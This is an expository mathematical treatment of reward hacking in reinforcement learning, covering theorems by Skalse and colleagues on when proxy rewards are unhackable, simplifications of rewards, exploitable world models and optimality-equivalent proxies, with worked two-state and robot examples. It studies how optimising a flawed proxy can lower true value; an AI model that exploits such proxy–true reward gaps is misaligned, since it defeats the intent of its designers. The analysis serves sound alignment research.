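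Suppose R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and non-trivial on a set of policies that contains an open set. Let π and π′ be any two policies in the larger set that have equal value under R₁. We want to show that they also have equal value under R₂.

We first find two policies in the open set to stand in for π and π′, which may lie far outside it. Starting from the visit counts f of any policy in the open set, we move a small fraction δ of the way towards the visit counts of π to get g, and the same fraction of the way towards those of π′ to get g′. If δ is small enough, g and g′ still lie in the open set, so each belongs to some policy there. The triangle formed by f, g and g′ is a scaled-down copy of the one formed by f and the visit counts of π and π′.

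The points that tie with g under R₁ form a flat slice through g, which is a line in the two-state world. The points that tie with g under R₂ form another. If the two slices were different, they would cross at g, and some points near g would have a higher value than g under R₁ and a lower value under R₂. Every point near g belongs to a policy in the set, so the pair would be hackable. So the two slices must be the same. For the rewards (4, 1) and (4, 0), the slices cross at an angle of about 14 degrees. Points in the gap on one side of g come from giving up some departures from state 0 for more than four times as many departures from state 1, which raises the true value and lowers the proxy value.

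The last step uses linearity to extend the result from the small triangle to the large one. Under either reward, the difference in value between g and g′ is δ times the difference between π and π′. Since π and π′ have equal value under R₁, g and g′ do too, so they lie in the same slice. The slice is the same for R₂, so g and g′ also have equal value under R₂, and dividing by δ shows that π and π′ do as well.

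By symmetry, every tie under R₂ is also a tie under R₁, so the two rewards have the same ties. Since they are unhackable, they never rank two policies in opposite ways, and so they are equivalent.

Because of the last step, a proxy that orders the policies in even one small neighbourhood correctly must order all policies correctly.

### How small is an equivalence class?

The dimension count also shows how much freedom the theorem leaves. Every trivial reward has the form γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where the potential Φ assigns one freely chosen number to each state. No two potentials give the same trivial reward. If two did, their difference D would satisfy D(s) = γE[D(s′)] everywhere, so the largest absolute value of D would be at most γ times itself and would have to be 0. The trivial rewards therefore span |S| of the |S||A| dimensions.

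Rescaling adds one free parameter, so the equivalence class of a non-trivial reward has |S| + 1 dimensions. With 10 states and 4 actions, the space of all rewards has 40 dimensions, the set of trivial rewards has 10, and the equivalence class of any non-trivial true reward has 11.

A proxy belongs to that class only if it satisfies 29 equations exactly. A proxy drawn at random from any continuous distribution has zero probability of doing so, just as a point chosen at random in a room has zero probability of lying on a given line.

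As in the two-state world, we can also compare rewards by their direction. Without its trivial part, each reward in this example is an arrow in 30 dimensions, and equivalent rewards point the same way. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between rewards by the angle between arrows like these, and they note that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. In 30 dimensions, the angle between them is typically between about 70 and 110 degrees.

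Although designers don't draw their proxies at random, a proxy written by hand or fitted to data will contain errors, and an error is harmless in this sense only if it stays within the 11 dimensions. An error of any size in any of the other 29 directions makes the proxy hackable or, in rare cases, trivial. The designer can't count on the true reward to cancel the error's effect either. *Calculus on MDPs* proves that adding a term to a reward preserves the policy ordering for every possible original reward only if the added term is trivial.

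Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, but training on a hackable proxy doesn't always end badly. Karwowski and colleagues tested how often it does in grid worlds, cliff-walking tasks, tree-shaped environments and environments with random transitions. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended it step by step into the other to get 10 proxies. Then they optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true value first rose and later fell. Nearly all of the proxies must have been hackable, so most hackable pairs didn't show this pattern. However, the figure excludes proxies that lowered the true value from the start, so it doesn't cover every case in which optimisation did harm.

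### Restricting attention to good policies

Excluding policies that no competent training process would produce does not rule out the reversals. Skalse and colleagues consider two ways to exclude such policies. The first keeps only policies whose proxy value is within some margin ε of the best possible, which they call ε-suboptimal. The second keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which in each state take some action with probability at least δ (unrelated to the δ in the proof). For any ε above 0 and any δ below 1, these sets contain open sets, so the theorem still applies.

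The two-state world shows why. With the true reward (4, 1) and the proxy (4, 0), the best policy under both is π₁₀, which always moves and has a true value of 5 and a proxy value of 4. Consider two policies that come close to it:

| Probability of leaving 0 | Probability of leaving 1 | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.69 | 3.72 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 4.64 | 3.76 |

Both policies are within 0.3 of the best proxy value, and in each state both take one action with probability at least 0.83. The first policy has a higher value under the true reward, but the second has a higher value under the proxy.

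Close to the best policy, the penalty for failing to leave state 0 is 1.5 times the penalty for failing to leave state 1 under the true reward, and 2 times under the proxy. The two rewards therefore rank any two policies in opposite orders if the ratio of their mistakes is between 1.5 and 2, however small the mistakes are. A smaller ε makes these reversals smaller but never removes them. Keeping the agent close to a trusted starting policy doesn't remove them either, because the neighbourhood of any policy contains an open set.

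If we set ε to exactly 0, only the policies with the highest proxy value remain. The reversals disappear because these policies all have the same proxy value, which makes the proxy trivial on this set. This holds for every proxy, including terrible ones. Suppose the proxy in the kitchen example is minus the true reward. The only optimal behaviour under this proxy is to stay in the hall forever, which has a true value of 0, the worst possible. The proxy is still unhackable on the set of proxy-optimal policies, because unhackability only concerns comparisons within a set and doesn't guarantee that any policy in it is good.

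### A second proof, for inaccurate models as well

Even with a correct reward, an agent can go wrong if it plans with an inaccurate model of how its environment responds to actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats this as the same kind of failure as reward hacking. Two models are exploitable if, under the same reward, they give some pair of policies strictly opposite rankings.

Suppose the kitchen robot plans with a simulator in which the kitchen door locks behind it, while the real door works normally. In the simulator, Shuttle enters the kitchen at once and can't get out, so its value is 9, compared with 4.74 in reality. The policy that crosses with probability 0.5 at each step and then stays in the kitchen is worth 8.18 in both, because it never tries to leave. Shuttle therefore ranks first in the simulator but is far worse than this policy in reality.

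The proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't carry over to this case. It compares the slices of two rewards within a single space of visit counts, and this works because changing the reward leaves the visit counts alone. If we change the model, the same policy gets different visit counts, and value depends on the transition probabilities in a nonlinear way. The 2026 proof therefore works directly with the action probabilities. It rests on the fact that a policy's value is always a ratio of two polynomials in these probabilities. In the two-state world, if p is the probability of leaving state 0 and q the probability of leaving state 1, the values are

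true value = (4p + q + 10pq)/(1 + p + q)

proxy value = (4p + 8pq)/(1 + p + q)

The gradient of a value lists how fast it rises as each probability increases. At p = q = 0.5, the gradient is (3.25, 1.75) for the true value and (3, 1) for the proxy value. The two gradients point in different directions, so some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. For example, lowering p to 0.48 and raising q to 0.55 takes the true value from 2.5 to 2.517 and the proxy value from 2 to 1.986.

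This works at any policy in an open set where the two gradients don't point in the same direction. Avoiding a reversal therefore requires the gradients to point in the same direction throughout the open set, wherever neither is zero. The values are ratios of polynomials, so a relation that holds throughout a small region also holds outside it, and the gradients line up at every policy that takes all actions with positive probability. Along a path through these policies on which the first value stays constant, every step is perpendicular to the first gradient and therefore to the second, so the second value also stays constant. The policies that share a given first value form one connected piece, so such a path links any two of them. The two values therefore have the same ties, and because the gradients point the same way, they rise together. This means they order these policies alike, and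 policies that give some actions a probability of 0 follow as limiting cases.

The resulting theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two nontrivial, nonequivalent ways of assigning values to policies rank some pair in the set in opposite orders. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues is the case where the rewards differ but the model is the same. The result also applies to two models with the same reward, which are exploitable unless they order the policies identically or one of them makes all policies equal. The same holds among nearly optimal policies and among nearly deterministic ones. Since it doesn't matter where the two sets of values come from, the theorem also covers an agent that optimises a flawed proxy inside a flawed simulator.

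### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues infer from their theorem that a reward function has to encode broad human values or risk being hacked. Some researchers see a reward as a way to specify one task, such as washing dishes, and others as a way to encode everything people care about. We can treat a task reward as a proxy for a true reward that expresses those broader values. The two are almost never equivalent, because the true reward depends on many things that the task reward ignores. By the theorem, they are then hackable, so a designer can't trust that optimising the task reward won't conflict with those values. Skalse and colleagues think encoding broad values may be too hard, and suggest that alternatives to optimising a reward may be more promising, such as imitating human behaviour or constraining what the agent may do.

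The kitchen example shows that a small difference between two rewards can be enough for hackability. Suppose the household also minds the noise of the door, so the broader reward subtracts 0.01 for each crossing. Shuttle crosses 10 times in discounted terms, so its value falls from 4.74 to 4.64. A policy that crosses from the hall with probability 0.098 at each step and then stays in the kitchen has a task value of 4.69 and loses only about 0.005 for noise. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable, but choosing Shuttle over the slower policy loses the household only about 0.04. The theorem guarantees that a reversal exists but sets no lower limit on its size. The claim that narrow rewards are dangerous requires reversals that are large and that training is likely to find.

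Skalse and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions, because their results only cover finite environments and rewards that depend on the current step, and because a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Their conclusion also assumes that a reward function can express broad values, which they note some scholars dispute. They are firmer about rewards that a system learns from human feedback or demonstrations, which they consider almost certainly hackable. They therefore say that developers should use these rewards to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validate the policy itself before deploying it.

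## Do other unhackable proxies exist when only a few policies are possible?

The theorem that only equivalent and trivial proxies are unhackable doesn't cover finite sets of policies. If a robot can follow only the policies on a fixed list, the list may contain no policy that exposes a disagreement between two rewards. The most familiar finite set is the set of deterministic policies. An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| of them.

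Skalse and colleagues proved in a second theorem that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies, apart from an exception described below, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. The stay counter is an example on the set of Rest, Settle and Shuttle, because it ties Shuttle with Rest but doesn't reverse the true reward's ranking of any two policies.

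### Turning a reward until two policies tie

To prove the theorem, start from a non-trivial true reward R and change it gradually until it becomes −R, which reverses every strict preference of R. Values change continuously with the reward, so no preference can flip without first becoming a tie. A finite set has finitely many preferences, so there is a first moment at which one of them becomes a tie, and we stop there. The reward we have reached ties two policies that R separates, so it isn't equivalent to R. No preference has reversed yet, so the pair is unhackable. (Ties in R may break along the way, but a broken tie is not a reversal.)

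The reward at the stopping point also has to be non-trivial. The straight path from R to −R passes through the zero reward, which gives every policy the same value, so we need a path that avoids the trivial rewards.

In the two-state world, shaping reduces every reward to a point (x, y), and the policies π₁₀, π₁₁, π₀₀ and π₀₁ have values x + y, x/2, y/2 and 0. Only the origin is trivial. Let the true reward be (4, 1) again. We can rotate it around the origin to (−4, −1). Clockwise, the first tie comes at y = 0, where π₀₀ and π₀₁ both have value 0. Counterclockwise, it comes at x = y, where π₁₁ ties with π₀₀. The rewards at these two ties are both unhackable proxies for these four policies.

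When all policies are allowed, rotating the reward even slightly reverses the ranking of some pair of policies, so there is no first tie to stop at.

### When all visit counts lie on one line

The original theorem requires only that the set contain two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this is not enough. Suppose the kitchen robot can only choose between Rest and Settle. A reward that ranks Settle above Rest is equivalent to the true reward, one that ranks it below Rest is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial. Every unhackable proxy is therefore either equivalent to the true reward or trivial.

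Adding policies doesn't necessarily make other unhackable proxies possible. Suppose the robot may wait in the hall for any length of time but never leaves the kitchen once it is there. If c is its visit count for crossing to the kitchen, its four visit counts are 10 − 10c, c, 9c and 0, so the visit counts of all such policies lie on one line. Rest has c = 0, Dawdle has c = 0.34 and Settle has c = 1. The value of a policy is linear in c, so under any given reward, crossing sooner either always raises the value, always lowers it or never changes it. The 2026 paper proves that when the visit counts of a set of policies lie on one line, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent rewards is hackable on that set.

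The original proof fails at the step that requires a path around the trivial rewards. If π₁₀ and π₀₁ are the only policies in the two-state world, every reward with x + y = 0 is trivial. These rewards form a line that separates (4, 1) from (−4, −1), so every path between those two rewards crosses the line. Because the two policies have linearly independent visit counts, the proof concludes that the set of trivial rewards has two fewer dimensions than the set of all rewards, which would leave room for a path around it. But the set has only one fewer dimension, because a trivial reward can give the policies any shared value.

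The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts don't all lie on one line. The 2026 paper calls the earlier omission of this condition a minor oversight, and a designer needn't worry much about it. When the counts do all lie on one line, a non-trivial proxy gets either every comparison right or every strict comparison wrong. For example, on the set of policies that never leave the kitchen, the door counter is equivalent to the true reward, as it was when the door locked behind the robot.

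The same paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding guarantee for inaccurate models of the environment. The agent is equally likely to start in either of two states, and in each state one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. Of the three policies in the set, one always takes the rewarding action, one never does, and one takes it in only one of the states. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the first policy earns the most, the second earns nothing, and the third earns an amount strictly in between. All models are therefore equivalent on this set, although the visit counts don't lie on one line. We can always make two of these policies tie by adjusting a reward, but not by changing the transition probabilities.

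### Simplifications

An unhackable proxy may tie policies that the true reward ranks differently, and may rank policies differently that the true reward ties. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification of the true reward if it does only the first. A simplification turns at least one strict preference into a tie, keeps all existing ties and reverses no strict preference.

Simplifying a reward in several steps always yields an unhackable proxy, which is not true of other edits. If one proxy simplifies the true reward and another simplifies that proxy, the later proxy also simplifies the true reward, because each step can make policies tie but never breaks a tie. The designer who edited the stay counter in the first section went wrong by breaking the tie between Shuttle and Rest. Two different simplifications of the same reward are also unhackable with respect to each other, since each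 either keeps the original's preference between two policies or turns it into a tie.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a house-cleaning robot to show how hard it is to simplify a reward. The robot can clean any combination of three rooms, including none, which gives eight deterministic policies. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for the rooms cleaned. The table lists the rewards for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen in that order.

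| True reward | Proxy | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | Unhackable | The kitchen can make up for one other room but not outweigh it |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Hackable | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | Unhackable | Any two rooms are worth more than any single room |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | Hackable | The kitchen alone is worth 3, the attic and bedroom only 2.5 |

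The proxy (1, 1, 1) is a simplification of (1, 1.5, 2), which has no ties to break. But if (1, 1, 1) is the true reward, the proxy (1, 1, 0) is not a simplification of it, because the true reward ties cleaning only the attic with cleaning only the kitchen, and the proxy separates them. The reward (1, 1, 1) has no non-trivial simplification of this additive form, because a proxy that keeps the ties between single rooms must give all three rooms the same reward.

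Skalse and colleagues suggest that a proxy can safely leave out details that together matter less than any single detail it keeps. This works when the kept rooms are equally important, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the true reward is (1, 1.5, 0.8) for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen, which matters less than either of the other rooms. Under the proxy (1, 1.5, 0), the bedroom alone is worth 1.5, and the attic and kitchen together are worth 1. Under the true reward, the attic and kitchen are worth 1.8, more than the bedroom, so the pair is hackable. The safe limit is the smallest gap between the possible totals for the kept rooms. These totals are 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.5, so the designer could safely leave out a room worth up to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that they have no simple general rule, and that the designer has to check that the proxy doesn't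 reverse the order of any two sets of rooms.

One intended tie can also force others. Suppose the designer decides that the attic doesn't matter when the robot cleans the other two rooms. Because the rewards add up, the reward for the attic must then be 0, so the attic doesn't matter in any other case either. Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube, and setting the attic's reward to 0 flattens the cube into a square.

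These results also depend on the robot not acting at random. A robot that cleans only the attic with probability 0.9, and otherwise cleans nothing, has value 0.9 under both the true reward (1, 1, 1) and the proxy (1, 1, 0). A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has value 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy value but lowers the true value, so the first pair in the table becomes hackable once the robot can act at random.

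### Twelve sectors in the two-state world

In the two-state world we can find every unhackable proxy for the deterministic policies. There are six pairs of policies, and each pair ties along a line through the origin of the (x, y) plane:

| Tied policies | Line | Angle from the x-axis |
|---|---|---|
| π₀₀ and π₀₁ | y = 0 | 0° |
| π₀₀ and π₁₁ | y = x | 45° |
| π₀₁ and π₁₁ | x = 0 | 90° |
| π₀₀ and π₁₀ | y = −2x | 117° |
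| π₀₁ and π₁₀ | y = −x | 135° |
| π₁₀ and π₁₁ | y = −x/2 | 153° |

Six lines through one point cut the plane into 12 sectors. Within a sector no two policies tie, so all its rewards order the four policies the same way. Crossing a line swaps the two policies that tie on it. Four policies have 24 possible strict orderings, and Skalse and colleagues found by computer that rewards can produce exactly 12 of them, which matches the 12 sectors. The shared point also splits the six lines into 12 rays, and the rewards on each ray tie exactly one pair of policies. In the workshop version of the paper, Skalse and colleagues count 24 realisable orderings, 12 strict and 12 with ties, which correspond to the sectors and the rays.

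The other 12 strict orderings are impossible because the four values are not independent. For every reward in this world,

J(π₀₀) + J(π₁₁) = 1.5 · J(π₀₁) + 0.5 · J(π₁₀)

Both sides have a total weight of 2, so no reward can rank both π₀₀ and π₁₁ above both of the others, for example.

The true reward (4, 1) lies in the sector between 0° and 45°, where the order from best to worst is π₁₀, π₁₁, π₀₀, π₀₁. The edges of this sector are the rays through (1, 0) and (1, 1). These are its only non-trivial simplifications:

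| Reward | π₁₀ | π₁₁ | π₀₀ | π₀₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

No simplification lets a designer ignore the difference between the two best policies, π₁₀ and π₁₁. They tie only on the line y = −x/2, and rotating the reward to that line first takes it across y = 0, which reverses the order of π₀₀ and π₀₁.

Many more proxies are also equivalent when only the deterministic policies are possible. The rewards equivalent to (4, 1) over all policies are only those on the ray through it, but over the four deterministic policies they include every reward inside its 45-degree sector. These proxies are probably more useful to a designer than the ones the second theorem provides, which lie on the edge of a sector and so have no room for error on one side. A proxy well inside the sector can be slightly wrong in either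 direction and still order the four policies correctly.

### A test for simplifications

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether a reward has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set. It compares two numbers. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the visit counts of policies in the set differ from one another. Let D′ be the number of independent directions in which the visit counts of tied policies differ, taking all groups of tied policies together. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

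D′ ≤ D − 2

A reward orders the policies in the set according to a vector in D dimensions. To keep the existing ties, this vector must stay perpendicular to the D′ independent directions in which tied policies differ, which leaves D − D′ dimensions in which it can vary. If only one dimension is left, we can only lengthen or shorten the vector, set it to zero or reverse it, and none of these gives a non-trivial simplification. With two or more, we can rotate it from R towards −R without passing through zero, and the first new tie gives a non-trivial simplification. A reward whose tied policies already differ in many independent directions is therefore hard to simplify further.

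For the reward (4, 1) and the four deterministic policies, D is 2 and D′ is 0, so the test correctly finds a simplification. The reward (1, 0) ties π₀₀ with π₀₁, so D′ is 1 and the test finds none. None exists, because keeping that tie requires y = 0, and every reward of the form (x, 0) gives the same ordering, reverses it or ties all four policies.

However, the paper defines these dimensions as the number of linearly independent vectors, which gives a wrong answer if we apply it literally to the visit counts. The four policies have three linearly independent lists of visit counts. With D = 3, the test for (1, 0) becomes 1 ≤ 3 − 2, which holds even though no simplification exists. The lists lie in a plane that doesn't pass through the origin, so three of them are linearly independent, but the plane has only two dimensions, and D has to count those. The paper's proof assumes that only the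 zero arrow is trivial, which is true with D = 2 but not with D = 3.

This calculation doesn't come from either paper, but the problem comes from the same extra dimension that affected the second theorem. The same problem affects a corollary of the test, under which any reward with no ties on a finite set of at least two policies has a non-trivial simplification. Rest and Settle are again a counterexample, because the only way to simplify a preference between two policies is to tie them, which makes the reward trivial. The 2026 correction covers only the second theorem.

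### Infinite sets without an open subset

Some sets of policies are infinite but contain no open set, so neither theorem covers them. Skalse and colleagues give two examples, built from three policies A, B and C with visit counts that form a triangle. Suppose the true reward gives A, B and C values of 2, 1 and 0, and a proxy gives them 1, 0 and 0.

The first set consists of A and every policy on the edge between B and C. The proxy gives every policy on this edge the value 0 and ranks A above them. The true reward also ranks A first, so the proxy is a simplification.

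The other set, which Skalse and colleagues describe in the workshop version, contains all three edges of the triangle. It includes the policy one fifth of the way from C to A, which has a lower true value than B (0.4 versus 1) but a higher proxy value (0.2 versus 0). The true and proxy rewards are therefore a hackable pair on this set, and Skalse and colleagues state that only the trivial simplification is possible on it.

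Both sets are infinite, so the number of policies doesn't explain the difference. Two rewards that disagree about certain directions of change in the visit counts are hackable if the set contains two policies that differ in one of those directions. Two points on the edges of a flat triangle can differ in any direction within its plane, so any disagreement there makes the rewards hackable. In the first set, policies differ only along the edge from B to C or along a line from A to that edge, so some disagreements can involve only directions in which no two policies differ. Skalse and colleagues say they have not fully characterised which infinite sets allow this.

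### Do trained policies form a finite set?

Some training methods produce policies from a finite set. An agent that estimates how good each action is and always takes the one it rates highest follows a deterministic policy. If it instead takes a random action with some fixed probability, each deterministic policy has one noisy version, so the set is still finite.

Other methods adjust the action probabilities directly, usually through the weights of a neural network, and these probabilities can vary almost continuously. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so strictly speaking this set is finite too. But a fine grid of policies leaves a proxy much less room than four policies do. Suppose the agent in the two-state world can choose its probability of leaving each state in steps of 0.1. This gives 121 policies, including the following four:

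| Probability of leaving 0 | Probability of leaving 1 | Value under (4, 1) | Value under (1, 0) | Value under (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 4.36 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 4.33 | 0.89 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4.08 | 0.85 | 1.54 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.78 | 1.67 |

The proxy (1, 0) reverses the order of the first two policies, and (1, 1) reverses the order of the last two, so both simplifications of (4, 1) are now hackable. These two comparisons alone shrink the 45-degree sector around the true reward to less than 8 degrees, and the other policies on the grid can only shrink it further. By the second theorem, there is still an unhackable proxy on the edge of the remaining sector, but this proxy has to be much closer to the true reward. As the steps become finer, the sector narrows toward the single ray allowed by the theorem for all policies.

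Even a modest environment can have many deterministic policies. One with 10 states and 4 actions has 1,048,576. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, every policy's value lies between 0 and 10. If no two policies tie, at least two must have values that differ by less than 0.00001. A tiny error in the proxy can reverse their order, though the designer would lose almost no true reward as a result.

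A designer choosing between ten finished policies faces a small finite set, with only 45 pairs to compare. But a proxy that is unhackable on these ten may still have steered the training that produced them toward worse policies. To confirm that the proxy reverses none of the 45 pairs, the designer needs to know something about how the true reward ranks the policies. If they knew the full ranking, they could choose the best policy without a proxy.

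## Does sharing the true reward's best policy make a proxy safe?

A designer who only wants the best policy may not care how a proxy ranks the others. If training always found the policy with the highest proxy value, a proxy would be safe whenever that policy was also the best under the true reward. Such a proxy is still hackable if it ranks even one pair of bad policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

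Skalse and Abate therefore work with two relations between rewards. Two rewards are equivalent, in the sense used so far, if they order all policies the same way, and optimality-equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. Equivalent rewards are optimality-equivalent, but the converse is false. The impossibility theorem exempts only equivalent and trivial rewards.

In the two-state world, let the true reward again be (4, 1), which gives 4 for moving from state 0 to state 1 and 1 for moving back. Suppose the designer gets the sign of the smaller term wrong and uses the proxy (4, −1).

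| Reward | π₁₀ | π₁₁ | π₀₀ | π₀₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (4, 1) | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proxy (4, −1) | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

π₁₀ is the best policy under both rewards, but π₀₀ is better than π₀₁ under the true reward and worse under the proxy, so the pair is hackable. Suppose training starts at π₀₀ and changes the action in one state at a time, passing through π₀₁ and π₁₁ to π₁₀. The proxy value rises at every step, from −0.5 to 0, 2 and 3. The true value first falls from 0.5 to 0, then rises to 2 and 5. Training ends with a lower true value than it started with only if it stops at π₀₁.

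### Changes that keep the optimal policies

To describe all the proxies that share the true reward's optimal policies, we need to know how much reward the agent loses with each mistake. A state's value is the highest expected discounted reward that the agent can collect from that state on. Under (4, 1), the value is 6 in state 0 and 4 in state 1, since moving from state 0 gives 4 + 0.5 · 4 = 6 and moving from state 1 gives 1 + 0.5 · 6 = 4. An action's shortfall is how much less than the state's value the agent gets if it takes that action once and then acts optimally. Staying in state 0 has a shortfall of 6 − 0.5 · 6 = 3, and staying in state 1 has a shortfall of 4 − 0.5 · 4 = 2. Optimal actions have a shortfall of 0.

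Skalse and colleagues define an optimality-preserving transformation of a reward R₁ as follows. Choose any function Ψ that assigns a number to each state, and then choose a new reward R₂ such that

R₂(s, a) + γE[Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here R₂(s, a) is the average over possible next states.

Ψ becomes the new state value. The inequality means no action can bring the agent more than Ψ(s), and the equality means the old optimal actions bring exactly that much. Those actions, and no others, are therefore optimal under R₂. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards have the same optimal policies if and only if such a transformation turns one into the other.

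For example, if Ψ is 1/(1 − γ) in every state, an optimal action must have a reward of 1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1, and any other action must have a reward below 1. If we choose 0 for the others, the proxy rewards only optimal actions. In the two-state world this proxy is the reward (1, 1), because π₁₀ always moves.

The proxy (1, 1) penalises every mistake equally, whereas the true reward penalises staying in state 0 by 1.5 times as much as staying in state 1. A policy that always leaves state 0 and leaves state 1 with probability 0.6 has a higher true value than one that leaves state 0 with probability 0.7 and always leaves state 1 (4.08 to 4.00), but a lower proxy value (1.54 to 1.67). The proxy is therefore hackable, even though the policy that maximises it also maximises the true reward.

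The shortfalls also show how the two relations differ. By the definition of a shortfall, any reward satisfies

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − shortfall(s, a)

where V is its state value. The first two terms are a shaping term with the potential −V, so they don't affect the ordering. Every reward is therefore equivalent to one that pays nothing for optimal actions and deducts the shortfall for each mistake. Shaping and successor redistribution leave the shortfalls unchanged, and scaling multiplies them all by the same number. This gives a simple test for each relation:

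| Relation to the true reward | What the proxy's shortfalls must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | They are the true shortfalls times one positive number |
| Optimality-equivalent | They are 0 for the same actions |

Under (4, 1), the shortfalls for staying in states 0 and 1 are 3 and 2. Under (1, 1) they are 1 and 1, and under (4, −1) they are about 2.33 and 0.67. These three rewards have the same optimal policy, but no two are equivalent.

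Skalse and Abate call a policy optimal only if it takes optimal actions in every state, including states the agent never visits. They point out that a policy can have the highest possible value J without being optimal in this sense. Suppose the kitchen robot's reward is minus the number of steps it spends in the kitchen. The robot starts in the hall, so it achieves the highest J by staying there, whatever it would do in the kitchen. Its policy is optimal in the stricter sense only if it would also leave the kitchen at once. The stricter definition is useful if the robot might someday start in the kitchen. In the two-state world the agent can start in either state, so the two definitions agree.

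### An arc instead of a ray

The policy π₁₀ is the unique best policy under a reward (x, y) exactly when moving beats staying in both states. Solving for the state values under π₁₀ gives (4x + 2y)/3 in state 0 and (2x + 4y)/3 in state 1. Staying for one step halves the value, so moving is better exactly when both state values are positive:

x + y/2 > 0 and y + x/2 > 0

The rays through (2, −1) and (−1, 2), at about −27 and 117 degrees, bound this region. The arc between them spans about 143 degrees, or 40 percent of all directions. Every reward in this arc has the same optimal policy as (4, 1), while the rewards equivalent to (4, 1) fill a single ray. The proxy (4, −1) is inside the arc, since 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and −1 + 2 = 1 are both positive.

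The arcs for the other three deterministic policies span 90 degrees for π₀₁ and about 63 degrees each for π₀₀ and π₁₁. On the four rays between neighbouring arcs, two policies tie for first place, and at the origin all policies tie. So this world has nine classes of optimality-equivalent rewards but infinitely many classes of equivalent rewards.

The difference is even greater in larger environments. With 10 states and 4 actions, an equivalence class has 11 dimensions out of 40. If the true reward has one optimal action in each state, its optimality-equivalence class has all 40, because the designer can freely choose 10 state values and 30 positive shortfalls. Each tie between optimal actions removes one dimension, since the proxy has to keep that tie exactly. With a perfect optimiser, though, the proxy can break such ties as long as every policy optimal under the proxy is also optimal under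 the true reward.

A class with full dimension tolerates small errors in every direction. If every entry of the averaged reward changes by less than ε, then the value of taking any action and acting optimally afterwards changes by less than ε/(1 − γ). The gap between two actions' values shrinks by less than 2ε/(1 − γ), so the optimal policy stays the same if this bound is no more than the smallest positive shortfall. For (4, 1), the smallest shortfall is 2 and γ is 0.5, so each entry can be off by less than 0.5. With γ = 0.99 and the same smallest shortfall, the limit would be 0.01, because small errors can add up over many steps.

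Combining such proxies is also safe for a perfect optimiser. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that a policy that is optimal under two rewards is also optimal under any sum of them with non-negative weights. In the two-state world, such a sum of two rewards in the arc is therefore also in the arc.

The optimal policy is still hard to preserve by luck. The environment with 10 states and 4 actions has about a million deterministic policies, and apart from ties each reward makes exactly one of them optimal, so on average each policy is optimal for only about a millionth of all reward directions. The designer still needs to know a good deal about which actions are best. Writing the proxy that gives a reward of 1 for optimal actions requires knowing all of those actions, and a designer who knew them could program the policy directly.

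### When the designer doesn't know the true reward

The proxy (4, −1) is the true reward (4, 1) plus a term that deducts 2 for moving from state 1 to state 0. Adding this term to (4, 1) leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but adding it to (1, 1) gives (1, −1), under which π₁₁ is optimal and π₁₀ isn't, so a designer can rely on the term only if they already know something about the true reward.

What terms could a designer add safely without knowing the true reward? *Calculus on MDPs* proves that, for a reward term F, the following conditions are equivalent:

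1. Adding F to any reward keeps the ordering of all policies.
2. Adding F to any reward keeps the set of optimal policies.
3. Every policy is optimal under F alone.
4. Under F alone, all the actions available in any reachable state have the same optimal value.

The key step is showing that the second condition implies the third. If adding F preserves the optimal policies of every reward, it preserves those of the zero reward. All policies are optimal under the zero reward, so all must be optimal under F, which means F is trivial. The third condition implies the first because adding a trivial reward preserves the ordering of policies. The first implies the second because the same ordering has the same optimal policies.

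The fourth condition restates the third state by state. If two actions in a reachable state had different optimal values under F, a policy that reached the state and took the worse action would not be optimal. Conversely, if all actions in each reachable state have the same optimal value, every policy is optimal.

So when the same term has to work for every possible true reward, asking it to preserve the optimal policies is as demanding as asking it to preserve the whole ordering. Only trivial terms do either. This holds even if the designer knows the environment perfectly, because the argument varies only the original reward. (Ng, Harada and Russell's necessity theorem also lets the environment vary.)

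The result applies to a fixed term, chosen before the true reward is known. A rule that depends on the true reward can preserve every reward's optimal policies without preserving its ordering of policies. For example, it can replace each reward with one that gives 1 for the original's optimal actions and 0 for the others. So a change can preserve the optimal policies without preserving the ordering only when it depends on the true reward, or when the designer needs it to work for just one reward.

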